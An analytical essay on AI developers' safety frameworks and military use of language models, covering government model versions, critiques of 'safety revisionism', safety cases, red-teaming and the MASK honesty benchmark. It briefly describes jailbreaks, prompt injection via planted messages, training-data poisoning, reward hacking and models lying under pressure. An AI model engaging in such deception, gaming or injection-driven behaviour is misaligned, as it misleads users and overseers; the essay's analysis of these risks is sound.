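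Anthropic comes closest to covering military reliance on AI. One of its thresholds concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and could "deliberately or inadvertently" carry out sabotage. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and says it may later apply to systems in government. The sabotage counts only if it makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy also names weapons development as a field in which automated research could threaten international security, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research.

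OpenAI's framework lists training for "uncertainty estimation and reliable answers" among possible safeguards against a model causing severe harm on its own. Military users would want this training, but the framework makes it optional and specifies no error rate for it.

### Trusted customers and government versions

The frameworks also allow weaker restrictions for customers the developer trusts. OpenAI can use what it calls "trust-based access" to argue that a release is safe because the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. Its evidence could include identity checks, an established customer relationship or a special usage policy. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Since October 2024 it has accepted access controls and monitoring for these users, whereas a general release would have to withstand intensive attempts to break its safeguards. Google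 DeepMind may skip its capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't name armed forces in these clauses, but a defence ministry is an obvious candidate for an exemption. The exemptions make sense, because a laboratory working on defences against biological weapons has to ask questions that a public chatbot should refuse. But vetting only guards against users with bad intentions, and a model can still give wrong coordinates to an officer with the highest security clearance.

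Some developers also train separate versions for government. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies that work on classified networks. The company said these models refused less often when given classified material and handled some important languages and dialects better. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models, but it does not appear to have published separate results for them.

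Anthropic's current policy doesn't clearly require it to report on the risks of models released only to government. Its Risk Reports must cover all "publicly deployed" models and certain powerful internal ones, but the policy doesn't mention government-only models. Anthropic may analyse similar models together, so a report on a public model could also cover a government version. It may redact material for national security or contractual reasons, but must disclose that it has done so. An outside reviewer must see the report with almost nothing redacted if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The same applies if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the published version leaves out information essential to judging the risk.

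At OpenAI, a version fine-tuned from a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless the company has reason to believe the new version's capabilities have increased significantly. This is reasonable for the dangers OpenAI tracks, because the company already runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, and the results should apply fairly well to a government version with fewer refusals. Its tests of safeguards would apply less well, because the government version may have different safeguards.

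Neither kind of test shows whether the extra training made the model better or worse at the customer's job. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment when a new version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, if that gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. A version that became less accurate would not meet that condition. So even if every government model received the same safety tests as its public counterpart, a military buyer would still have to measure the model's errors separately.

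### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (October 2024) that the concern with extreme weapons had distorted government policy too. Their main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model at the time passed that threshold, so the military could use existing models without triggering the reporting requirement, however dangerous the use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

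The authors call the threat from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "hypothetical" and describe policymakers as fixated on it. That description is now partly out of date, because developers also track cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the break-in at Hugging Face actually happened. But the authors' complaint about military uses doesn't depend on catastrophic misuse being imaginary, and policymakers could take both dangers seriously.

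They wanted attention to shift to intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which armed forces call ISTAR. They wrote that three Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, relied on error-prone predictions from personal data and contributed to many civilian deaths in Gaza. They acknowledged that none of the three is a foundation model. Their examples of foundation models were mostly sales pitches, such as a proposal to use OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. A contractor, Primer Technologies, was also advertising software that would write targeting reports from public sources.

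Later accounts of Claude's use in the Maven targeting platform support the prediction that commercial models would be used in targeting, but they don't show how often the models make errors there. The Israeli systems are a different kind of software, so they can't be used to estimate that rate either.

#### Personal data in the training sets

Developers train their models partly on personal information taken from the web or bought from data brokers. Researchers have recovered some of this information from models' answers, and Khlaaf and colleagues argue that no existing method reliably prevents this. An adversary could therefore use a widely available model to monitor or target the people whose data went into it. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets, and to make restrictions on the sale of such data also cover models trained on it.

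One of the paper's examples suggests that removing personal data from training sets would leave much of the danger in place. Someone combined smart glasses with a commercial face-recognition service, which found web pages about a stranger. A language model then extracted the stranger's name and job from those pages. The personal data came from the web at the moment of use, so a model trained on none of it might have done just as well. The paper also points out that governments can buy personal data directly from brokers. The ability to sort through huge amounts of data is probably more useful for targeting than anything a model retains from training, and cleaner training sets wouldn't remove that ability.

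The authors also use these attacks to argue that there is little point in restricting the release of a model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces). That goes too far, because an attacker who recovers fragments of training data or imitates some of a model's behaviour has less than someone who holds the complete weights and can run or alter the model freely.

#### A shared supply chain

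Their security argument is stronger. Military and safety-critical projects require traceability, meaning that developers document every component and step so that others can check for tampering. Few commercial models could meet that requirement, because their developers train them on vast collections of web pages and then refine them using ratings from people the military customer has never vetted. Researchers have shown that outsiders can get malicious examples into training sets of this size, and a hostile or careless rater could make a model worse on selected subjects. Moving the finished model to a classified network wouldn't fix these problems.

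Military use of a commercial model also lets an enemy practise attacks on the public version, and methods that defeat one model often work on others. A classified network stops the enemy from typing requests into the military version, but that version may still process messages and web pages the enemy has written. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, warned of "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and did not recommend them for operational use.

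Khlaaf and colleagues overstate the case when they write that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. Experiments on some models can't show that this is true of every model, or of a military installation with extra filters and limited permissions. The attack studies they cite are research demonstrations and don't document attacks on military language models in service. Such attacks might stay secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

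The developers' frameworks cover part of this problem. OpenAI requires security checks on software suppliers for models at the High level. Anthropic plans to search its development records for suspicious behaviour by insiders and for training data that doesn't fit its published principles for Claude. But both companies chose their protections with catastrophic misuse in mind, and a military customer may need different ones. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, including those compromised by a foreign state, from the threats its main security standard must withstand. It reasoned that the biological threat at that level comes from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to happen through a flaw in the safeguards than through theft by an employee. That reasoning is fair for biological weapons, but the greatest danger to an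 army could be one employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

The authors suggest that governments look into building separate models for military use only. They concede that a military model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data to someone who studied its answers. They don't discuss a further drawback, which is that far fewer people would be looking for faults in a secret model. Millions of people use the commercial models, and some developers pay outsiders to find flaws in them.

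### Whether the frameworks were meant for this

The developers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that they wrote the frameworks to prevent rare catastrophes and do not present them as certificates for military use. Anthropic describes its policy as only one part of its approach to safety and says it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and other research. OpenAI likewise says its other safety work covers many smaller harms. Omitting map coordinates does not make a policy on biological weapons worse. But in making this reply, the developers also concede the critics' point that such tests are no evidence of accuracy.

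The companies haven't always kept the distinction clear. Google DeepMind's public page about its policy, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, describes the framework as a set of protocols that ensure its most advanced models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". But the framework's assessments test for dangerous abilities.

The frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. Lawmakers who build on them may inherit their narrow scope, which is close to what Khlaaf and colleagues feared in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company can't be fined under this rule for an inaccurate system if its framework promises nothing about accuracy.

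Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, also scored how well the frameworks handle the risks they do cover. They assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 54%, so impossible criteria alone don't explain the low scores.

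The scores call for some caution because the team assessed written commitments, which may differ from what the companies do, and used a standard that one of its members had helped develop. Anthropic and Google have also issued new versions of their frameworks since the study.

Every company assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The Pentagon's standard at least has such conditions for ranking risks. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, but gives none for how likely that harm would have to be before the company must hold a model back.

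## Have developers changed what "safety" means in defense?

Khlaaf and West argued in April 2025 that AI developers have changed what "safety" means in defense, and that this will make military systems more dangerous. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" research groups of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing the methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones, often under the same names.

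The argument begins with Chauncey Starr's view that a society decides how much risk to accept and engineers only measure the risk. No society has yet made that decision for military AI. AI companies have made it themselves, and they defend their judgments by pointing to an arms race with China and to threats to human existence. They have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakened their meaning. Officials who know these terms from older weapons programs may therefore approve AI systems that nobody has shown to be safe. The evidence is strongest for the change in vocabulary and weakest for the claim that officials are misled.

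### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and West report that Starr saw it as a sign of autocracy when experts decide which risks a society should accept. Starr was not hostile to the military. He worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power, and he thought President Truman had been right to use atomic bombs against Japan.

Starr also compared two ways of weighing harm. On the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, because each additional day does the same person more harm than the one before. On the societal scale only the total counts, so the two are equal. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations relied too much on the societal scale and that democracies used a mixture. Khlaaf and West conclude from the military emphasis in US AI policy that the country is moving towards the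 scale Starr associated with autocracies. This conclusion goes well beyond their evidence. They cite no official or company that has weighed casualties this way, and a government can want military AI for many other reasons.

Starr's basic principle is sound, since no measurement can determine how many deaths a country should accept. But the history is messier than Khlaaf and West suggest. They write that American safety thresholds came largely from "broad democratic deliberations" and offer nuclear power during the Cold War as the model. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 but left the regulator at the time to work out what that meant. For about two decades, officials judged reactors safe enough without directly asking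 how safe that was. They designed against hypothetical severe accidents and relied on containment and distance to protect the public. Nobody had a method for quantifying the overall risk until 1975.

The NRC began to set numerical goals only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. An expert advisory committee drafted trial goals in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, invited public comment in 1982, and adopted goals for a two-year trial in 1983. One goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face. Another set the same limit for cancer deaths in the wider population. The process was fairly open, though experts wrote the first draft and appointed commissioners made the decision. The NRC history describes the choice of criteria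 as a predominantly social and political task, much as Starr would have.

By 1981, Starr was at the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body. His *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) also went beyond measuring risk. It proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he considered equivalent to the risks people normally accept in daily life, though he wanted designers to aim far lower. He also wanted safety rules to rely heavily on companies' financial interest in not wrecking their own plants. The NRC would check that companies acted on that interest and would set rules for features such as containment, which protect the public but not the plant.

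The engineer whom Khlaaf and West cite against self-interested technologists once proposed, while working in an industry, a limit on how many deaths the public should accept. The engineer only proposed the limit, and the NRC was free to refuse it, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. It is fair to ask whether anyone independent can refuse the limits that AI companies propose.

Starr's figures are also inconsistent, though this doesn't affect the argument about AI. In a footnote, Khlaaf and West quote his design target as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year, or 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 per million. They copied the figures accurately from the abstract of Starr's paper, and the NRC history repeats them. The abstract also describes the target as about one-hundredth of the lowest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. If that natural risk is one in a million a year,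 10⁻⁸ is right, and if it is one in 100,000, 0.1 per million is right. The abstract doesn't give the natural risk, so it is unclear from the abstract which figure Starr meant.

### The missing number

Khlaaf and West write that the United Nations and other governing bodies have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable. The Pentagon's rules don't settle this either, since they set no required error rate for language models or even for autonomous weapons.

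Yet the same paper urges officials to preserve "established military standards and risk thresholds". In the AI Now Institute's announcement of the paper, Khlaaf complains of claims that "fail to meet even the most basic safety thresholds". A system can't fail a threshold that doesn't exist, so the two positions fit together only if she and West mean that general military standards already apply to AI but nobody has decided how often a particular AI system may make a particular dangerous error. This is probably true, but it is also true of many older weapons, because the Pentagon's system safety standard lets a senior official accept even a High risk.

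Khlaaf and West's paper presents safety integrity levels as risk thresholds, in a table that equates level 2 with 99% to 99.9% "safety". But engineers can choose a level only after someone has decided how much risk may remain. Suppose a chemical plant without protection would have a deadly leak once every 10 years, and the regulator will tolerate one every 5,000 years. The protection must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which falls within level 2. The engineers can't calculate that factor until the regulator sets the tolerable rate. Nobody has publicly set an equivalent limit for a language model that helps to choose targets.

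Even a numerical threshold of this kind would cover only part of the danger. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. But armies have to expect sabotage, and an enemy who plants false messages will change methods once the old ones stop working. A threshold for ordinary errors would still be useful, since testers can count those. Khlaaf and West don't discuss how much of the nuclear example applies when someone is trying to make the system fail.

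They also accept that agreeing on thresholds could take "years or decades", and until then they want the military to apply its existing standards to AI. Those standards would require programs to look for hazards and document them, but an official could still accept a risk that the public might have refused.

### The arms race argument

Companies' arms-race arguments are easy to find. Khlaaf and West cite a January 2025 Wall Street Journal article by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger on keeping America's AI advantage over China. They also cite a Financial Times piece in which Amodei called on democracies to "maintain the lead". Two months later Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned in TIME of a "nuclear-level risk" from superintelligent AI.

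It is harder to find a risk threshold that any company derived from these arguments. The developers' frameworks do not say how many deaths from mistaken strikes would be tolerable, so the companies have mostly left that question open. The nearest thing to support for Khlaaf and West came later, in February 2026, when Anthropic cut back its promises because of competition. But those promises concerned catastrophic dangers, and the rivals included other American companies.

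The paper also treats fear of existential risk as a pretext for speeding up military adoption. Some people do argue that democracies must build such a dangerous technology before their enemies do. But the same fear can slow a company down. In 2026 OpenAI delayed work on Astra and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of the catastrophic dangers its framework tracks.

The Pentagon itself provided the clearest case of using a race to justify a risk tolerance. Its January 2026 AI strategy treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than flawed AI. The officials behind it serve an elected government, so it is hard to argue that technologists took this decision from the public. Khlaaf and West could reply that winning an election is not the same as holding a debate about acceptable deaths. They want new bodies in which civil society, legislatures and judges would deliberate on the thresholds.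 That proposal still makes sense, but governments would have to act on it, and companies could only be asked not to obstruct it.

Khlaaf and West make their own arms race argument that lower standards may weaken the United States against China, because unreliable systems cause military mistakes and have flaws that enemies can exploit. This is plausible, but whether the United States would fall behind depends on how carefully China tests its systems, and Khlaaf and West offer no evidence on that.

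### Did the developers invite state control?

Leicht's March 2025 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, gives another account of what the developers' warnings did. Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about something out of ordinary politics and into the hands of security officials. Leicht argued that this was not yet happening to AI on any large scale. AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget, and President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely as a civilian project. But so many people were predicting state control that policy groups had begun to adapt their work to it, which made it more likely.

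Leicht lists incentives for making such predictions. Leading developers could use close ties with government to keep out newer rivals, and defence contractors would win business. Safety advocates might find Republicans more willing to control a strategic weapon than to regulate a commercial product. He presents these as plausible motives and does not claim to prove that anyone acted on them.

A year later, *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, applied a similar idea to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic and other companies had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread, with the companies acting as responsible stewards. The government could accept that AI was that dangerous and conclude that no private company should control it.

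If this is right, power shifted in a way Khlaaf and West did not foresee. They worried about technologists making decisions that belong to public bodies. In 2026 the government insisted on its authority over military AI, but the public still had no say in what error rate was acceptable.

The causal claim is doubtful, though. The appeals judges who upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk did not need a comparison with nuclear weapons to fear that a supplier might withhold its product during a war. The Pentagon also signed agreements with other companies that had described their technology as dangerous. The outcome seems to have depended on whether a company and the Pentagon could agree on terms. Takshashila Institution itself thought a negotiated settlement was more likely than a court fight, but that prediction has not come true so far.

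Leicht warned that once AI becomes a security matter, officials can dismiss outside experts by saying that they don't know what the secret systems can do. Khlaaf and West similarly complain that corporate secrecy hides how companies build the models and military classification hides how armies use them. Together these leave outsiders with very little to check.

### A safety case that sets its own target

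The paper's most technical criticism concerns safety cases. Khlaaf and West insist that someone with the authority to do so must first decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers must then turn that decision into requirements, look for hazards and add protection. Finally, the safety case sets out the evidence that the system meets the requirements.

Critics say Google DeepMind used a safety case to set its safety target, when the target should come first. An early version of its Frontier Safety Framework provided for "a robustness target set based on a safety case", taking account of the dangerous capability and the setting in which people would use the model. Robustness here means how well the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. If the target comes from the safety case, the company chooses the standard it must meet. A bridge builder could likewise work out what load a finished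 bridge can bear and truthfully announce that it meets a standard of exactly that load, without showing whether lorries can cross safely.

Khlaaf and West also object that the framework lists the safety case among its safeguards. A safety case is valuable for the analysis behind it, and it can't block a dangerous answer as a filter can. In a fault tree, for example, engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they ask what would happen if each part failed.

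The objection about the order of work is partly right. Engineers do argue about targets inside a safety case, and Khlaaf and West themselves write that a case must demonstrate that its targets are well-founded. An aircraft designer who starts from a limit on crashes will derive a much narrower limit for the failure of one pump. Google DeepMind's robustness target could be a limit of this kind. The company also called the approach a safety case "with red-team validation", which suggests that people would test the safeguards after it set the target. Google DeepMind has since rewritten the framework.

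The early wording lacked the broad limit from which a robustness target should follow. Stelling and colleagues later gave every developer low scores for defining acceptable risk, which suggests that this problem continued after the wording changed.

Khlaaf and West find a similar weakness in what AI companies call an "affirmative case". Such a case might claim that a model will not "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine our safety measures" or cause a large-scale catastrophe. They object that the companies don't define "undermine", "autonomously" or "catastrophe", or say how unlikely these outcomes must be. A claim about storing one missile aboard one class of ship is much easier to prove wrong.

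#### The reply from authors of AI safety cases

People who write safety cases for AI can answer that they are extending an engineering method to a new kind of danger. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could argue that its model is unable to cause one, that controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisors. This approach keeps the engineering practice of supporting a large claim with smaller arguments and evidence, but the claim is now that a catastrophe is unlikely rather than that the system is safe in a stated use.

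Traditional safety engineers have also adapted the method, with Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) proposing a way to build safety cases for AI systems, including general-purpose ones, in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Their group includes John McDermid, whose other work Khlaaf and West cite as an authority on what safety means, so Khlaaf and West can't fairly treat every new use of the term as a trick by companies. In a footnote, they credit the proposal with trying to make general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it has no concrete risk thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable. Khlaaf herself worked with OpenAI staff in 2022 on a hazard analysis for models that write computer code, and in their 2025 paper she and West accept that adapting safety engineering to tests of capabilities can be constructive.

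Another dispute is about bias, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft. Khlaaf and West reply that engineers already have a remedy called a defeater, a stated reason why a claim in the case might be false. For a translation tool, a defeater might be that the test messages were clearer than real ones. The engineers must then answer the objection with evidence or weaken their claim. The method is good, but it works only if someone is willing to write down awkward objections, and a developer assessing its own product has reason to leave them out.

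#### Dangers that have never happened

Defenders of the developers' approach can also point out that new dangers have no failure record. No model has helped start a pandemic, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. A company can still test whether a model has the knowledge needed to help start one, and if the model lacks it, the company may not need a probability.

Nuclear history gives this reply some support. Reactor engineers worked for two decades from imagined accidents and cautious assumptions, and testing a model for a dangerous ability is a similar way to work without a failure rate. Khlaaf and West are too quick to treat a hypothetical scenario as a defect in itself, because engineers have always had to imagine how new machines might fail.

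But the reply applies only to unprecedented dangers. Mistranslation is an ordinary error, and an army can test for it and count the dangerous mistakes. A lack of data on engineered pandemics doesn't justify a lack of data on errors in map coordinates.

### Red-teaming and stress testing

"Red-teaming" has changed meaning more than once. In military exercises, the red team plays the enemy. In cybersecurity, as Khlaaf and West explain, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether its defenders notice and how they respond. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful answers. They then train the model or adjust its safeguards to prevent those answers.

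Khlaaf and West think developers probably wanted something closer to boundary testing or stress testing. In these tests, engineers start with a written requirement and push the system to the limits of its required operating conditions, and sometimes beyond, to find out how it fails.

| | AI red-teaming, as developers commonly practise it | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A list of answers the model should never give | A written requirement, such as a maximum rate of wrong locations |
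| What testers try | Tricking the model into explaining how to make a weapon | Cut-off messages, mixed dialects, two people with the same name, ten times the usual volume |
| What counts as a failure | A harmful answer | A breach of the requirement, even if the answer looks harmless |
| What follows | New training or filters | A fix, a limit on use, or a decision not to field the tool |

A red team could report that it found 40 ways to trick the model and that the developer had blocked all of them. Those fixes would help, but a commander couldn't tell from the report how often the summaries are wrong, or even how many other tricks remain. Researchers have often found new ways around safeguards that developers added after such exercises, and Khlaaf and West cite that record when they call the safeguards brittle.

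The criticism applies more to how developers use red-teaming than to the technique itself. Military tools have enemies, so somebody should attack them deliberately, for instance by planting messages that hide an instruction to the model. If testers did this with the actual tool, its actual users and a written limit on errors, they would be both red-teaming and stress testing. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, took a similar position in November 2024, when two of its staff explained how to apply established software testing to AI red-teaming.

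The history of the word also weakens the suggestion of bad faith, since cybersecurity specialists adapted it from the military and most of them weren't trying to deceive anyone. Khlaaf and West partly allow for this when they write that the weakening of engineering principles may happen "purposely or inadvertently", although "co-option" in their title sounds deliberate. They show that the meanings differ and that the newer ones usually leave out the intended use, but not that anyone chose the words to borrow the reputation of the older methods.

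### Did the words mislead any officials?

The argument depends on someone responsible for approving a military system misunderstanding the terms. Khlaaf and West write that misused terms "can mislead duty holders", the defence expression for people who manage risk, but they do not name a duty holder who was misled or a system that someone approved as a result. The paper therefore supports a warning that this could happen. The AI Now Institute is less careful in its announcement, which describes the normalisation of untested and unreliable systems as having already happened.

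Some officials, including the Navy's chief information officer, understood the problem. Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's former working group on generative AI, warned of hallucinations and limited evaluation methods, according to the Takshashila Institution. But the people who write warnings are not always the ones who approve systems, and a program manager with a deadline may know much less about what a developer's tests cover.

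The changed vocabulary could also do the opposite harm by making officials impatient with safety as a whole. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and West point out that power plants owe much of their reliability to safety engineering. They think Vance could dismiss safety so easily because AI companies had attached the word to speculation about what a model might intend. The speech is a real example, but it doesn't show why Vance dismissed safety, and he might have been just as dismissive of anything that sounded like regulation.

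The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy may offer slightly better evidence. It uses the phrase "imperfect alignment" for the danger the Pentagon was willing to accept in exchange for speed. AI developers use "alignment" to mean that a model's goals and behaviour match what people intended. A safety engineer would have asked about wrong coordinates and missed warnings, which can occur even when a model's goals are the intended ones. The phrase suggests that some officials had adopted the developers' idea of what can go wrong, though it could also be loose wording. An approval file in which an official cited a developer's misuse tests as evidence of accuracy would be much stronger proof.

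## What have developers told military customers, and what does it establish?

The Pentagon hasn't published the files in which officials approve language models for use, so the best public evidence of what those officials have heard is what developers say when selling to the armed forces. Most of these assurances concern what a customer may do with a model or what the model will refuse to do. In some, developers call their models reliable, but they don't appear to have published an error rate for any military task.

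A buyer can easily confuse permission, refusal and performance. Permission is what the contract and the developer's usage policy allow, and a red line is a limit on that permission. Refusal is what the model, or the filters around it, will block. Performance is how often the answers are right. In the targeting cell, the contract may allow a summary and the model may produce it, but the summary can still give the wrong house.

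| Question | Typical assurance | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission: may the customer do this? | A red line against mass domestic surveillance | The signed contract, and records of how the customer used the model |
| Refusal: will the model or its filters block this? | Resistance to attempts to get around safeguards | Tests with forbidden requests, and with legitimate ones that should go through |
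| Performance: is the answer right? | A "reliable" model | Error rates on the customer's own task |

### Anthropic's assurances in 2025

Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reports that Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, called the Claude Gov models "safe, reliable, and capable" when the company announced them in June 2025. A month later, when it announced its Pentagon contract, Anthropic wrote that its commitment to responsible deployment, including "rigorous safety testing" and strict usage policies, made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". Usage policies only determine what customers are allowed to do with Claude, and whether the testing is evidence of accuracy depends on what Anthropic tested. A careful supplier may well still be a better partner for sensitive work.

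Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives an idea of what the phrase covered in 2025. The company tested for violations of its usage policy, for safety when the models operate a computer or write code, and for signs that the models might work against people's intentions. It also tested for "reward hacking", in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing it. After this testing, Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Sonnet 4 under Level 2. The reward hacking tests bear on performance, since a programmer can't rely on a model that fakes success. Most of the other tests concern harm a model might do or help with.

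The official who answered DefenseScoop also cited ISO/IEC 42001, describing it as certification "for responsible and safe AI". ISO (2023), which publishes the standard, calls it a management system standard. An organisation that adopts it sets up policies and procedures for governing its AI, checks how they work and corrects them. The standard addresses risks across the whole organisation, not the details of specific AI applications.

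Anthropic (2025) had been more exact in January, when it announced that the certificate covered its "AI management system". The certificate is independent evidence about how the company runs itself, because an accredited outside firm, Schellman Compliance, issued it. Anthropic lists testing to verify that "systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the framework behind the certificate, but the certificate includes no error rate for any model.

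The official's claim about security was more specific. Anthropic cited rankings from the security company CalypsoAI as evidence that Claude resisted jailbreaks and prompt injections better than any other model. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads. Resistance to prompt injection also protects accuracy when an enemy plants such instructions.

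Other tests from the same summer ranked models differently on jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models matched or slightly outperformed o3 at keeping their operators' hidden instructions secret. OpenAI is a competitor, its automatic grader made more mistakes when judging Claude, and it warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the comparison. Still, the results suggest that whether a model is the "most resistant" depends heavily on which attacks the testers try.

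### A test of honesty cited as a test of accuracy

Anthropic's official cited a benchmark called MASK to support the claim that Claude models were the least likely to hallucinate, but MASK's leaderboard doesn't rank models on hallucination. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to separate honesty from accuracy. It defines lying as stating something that contradicts the model's own belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. The paper explicitly distinguishes lies from hallucinations, because a model that hallucinates does not know that its answer is false.

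The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable statement, such as "the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%." The researchers ask the model about the statement several times in neutral terms and count a consistent answer as its belief. They then pressure the model to say something else, for instance by asking it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. An answer under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score measures whether the belief is true.

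A model that wrongly believes a bridge is in the next town, and still says so under pressure, would therefore count as honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Scale AI's public *MASK* leaderboard ranks models by how often they do not lie. Evasive answers count as not lying, and so do answers where the model has no stable belief to contradict. These cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a model can improve its score by dodging questions or being inconsistent. In the September 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored about 95% and shared first place with two other models, while Claude Opus 4 scored about 88%.

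Anthropic thus had reasonable grounds to claim that at least one Claude model rarely lies under pressure. That could matter in a headquarters, where a commander may press for an assessment that supports an existing plan. But the company cited the result as evidence about hallucination. Ren and colleagues had criticised Anthropic for the opposite confusion, because in 2023 it defined its honesty tests as checks that a model gives "accurate and factual information". The 2025 mistake appeared in one official's email to a reporter, and it doesn't show what Anthropic told the Pentagon.

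The claim about hallucination might still have been true. OpenAI found that both Claude models rarely made up facts about real people, but mainly because they often declined to answer. They declined as many as 70% of the questions across its hallucination tests. On a set of short factual questions, Claude's ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same as o3's.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A cautious model faces 100 questions, declines 70, and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. A bolder model answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. The cautious model hallucinates far less, but half of each model's answers are wrong, so a user who gets an answer from either is equally likely to be misled. OpenAI's questions were deliberately hard, and the models could not search the web, though they answer such questions very well when they can. An army therefore can't infer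 from these results how often a tool with access to the army's own documents would be wrong.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

A developer's assurance about which uses it permits lasts only as long as the policy behind it, and OpenAI's assurances to the military changed quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI presented its Pentagon contract as mostly administrative, with examples such as better health care for service members. It said that every use had to follow its usage policies. Harper reported for DefenseScoop that the company described these policies as prohibiting "the development or use of weapons". By the end of February 2026, OpenAI had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes".

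OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 28, 2026) claimed "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Outsiders can't check this because neither contract is fully public. OpenAI may not have been able to check it thoroughly either, since it prefaced a similar comparison with "based on what we know". The number of guardrails also matters less than what each one prevents.

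#### Red lines and contract terms

The company announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording it published is narrower. The Pentagon may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...". Because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person in the loop, it is unclear what this clause forbids beyond the existing rules. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those for which the same rules already require a person's approval.

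OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't give the Pentagon more freedom. The published wording gives a date for Directive 3000.09 but not for "Department policy" in general, and the company's claim may depend on unpublished wording. Whether OpenAI is right matters more now that the White House has ordered an update of the directive.

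One sentence in the published wording deals with performance. It cites the directive and requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence restates what the Pentagon already had to do and sets no error rate. It also doesn't appear to cover a model that only summarises reports for analysts.

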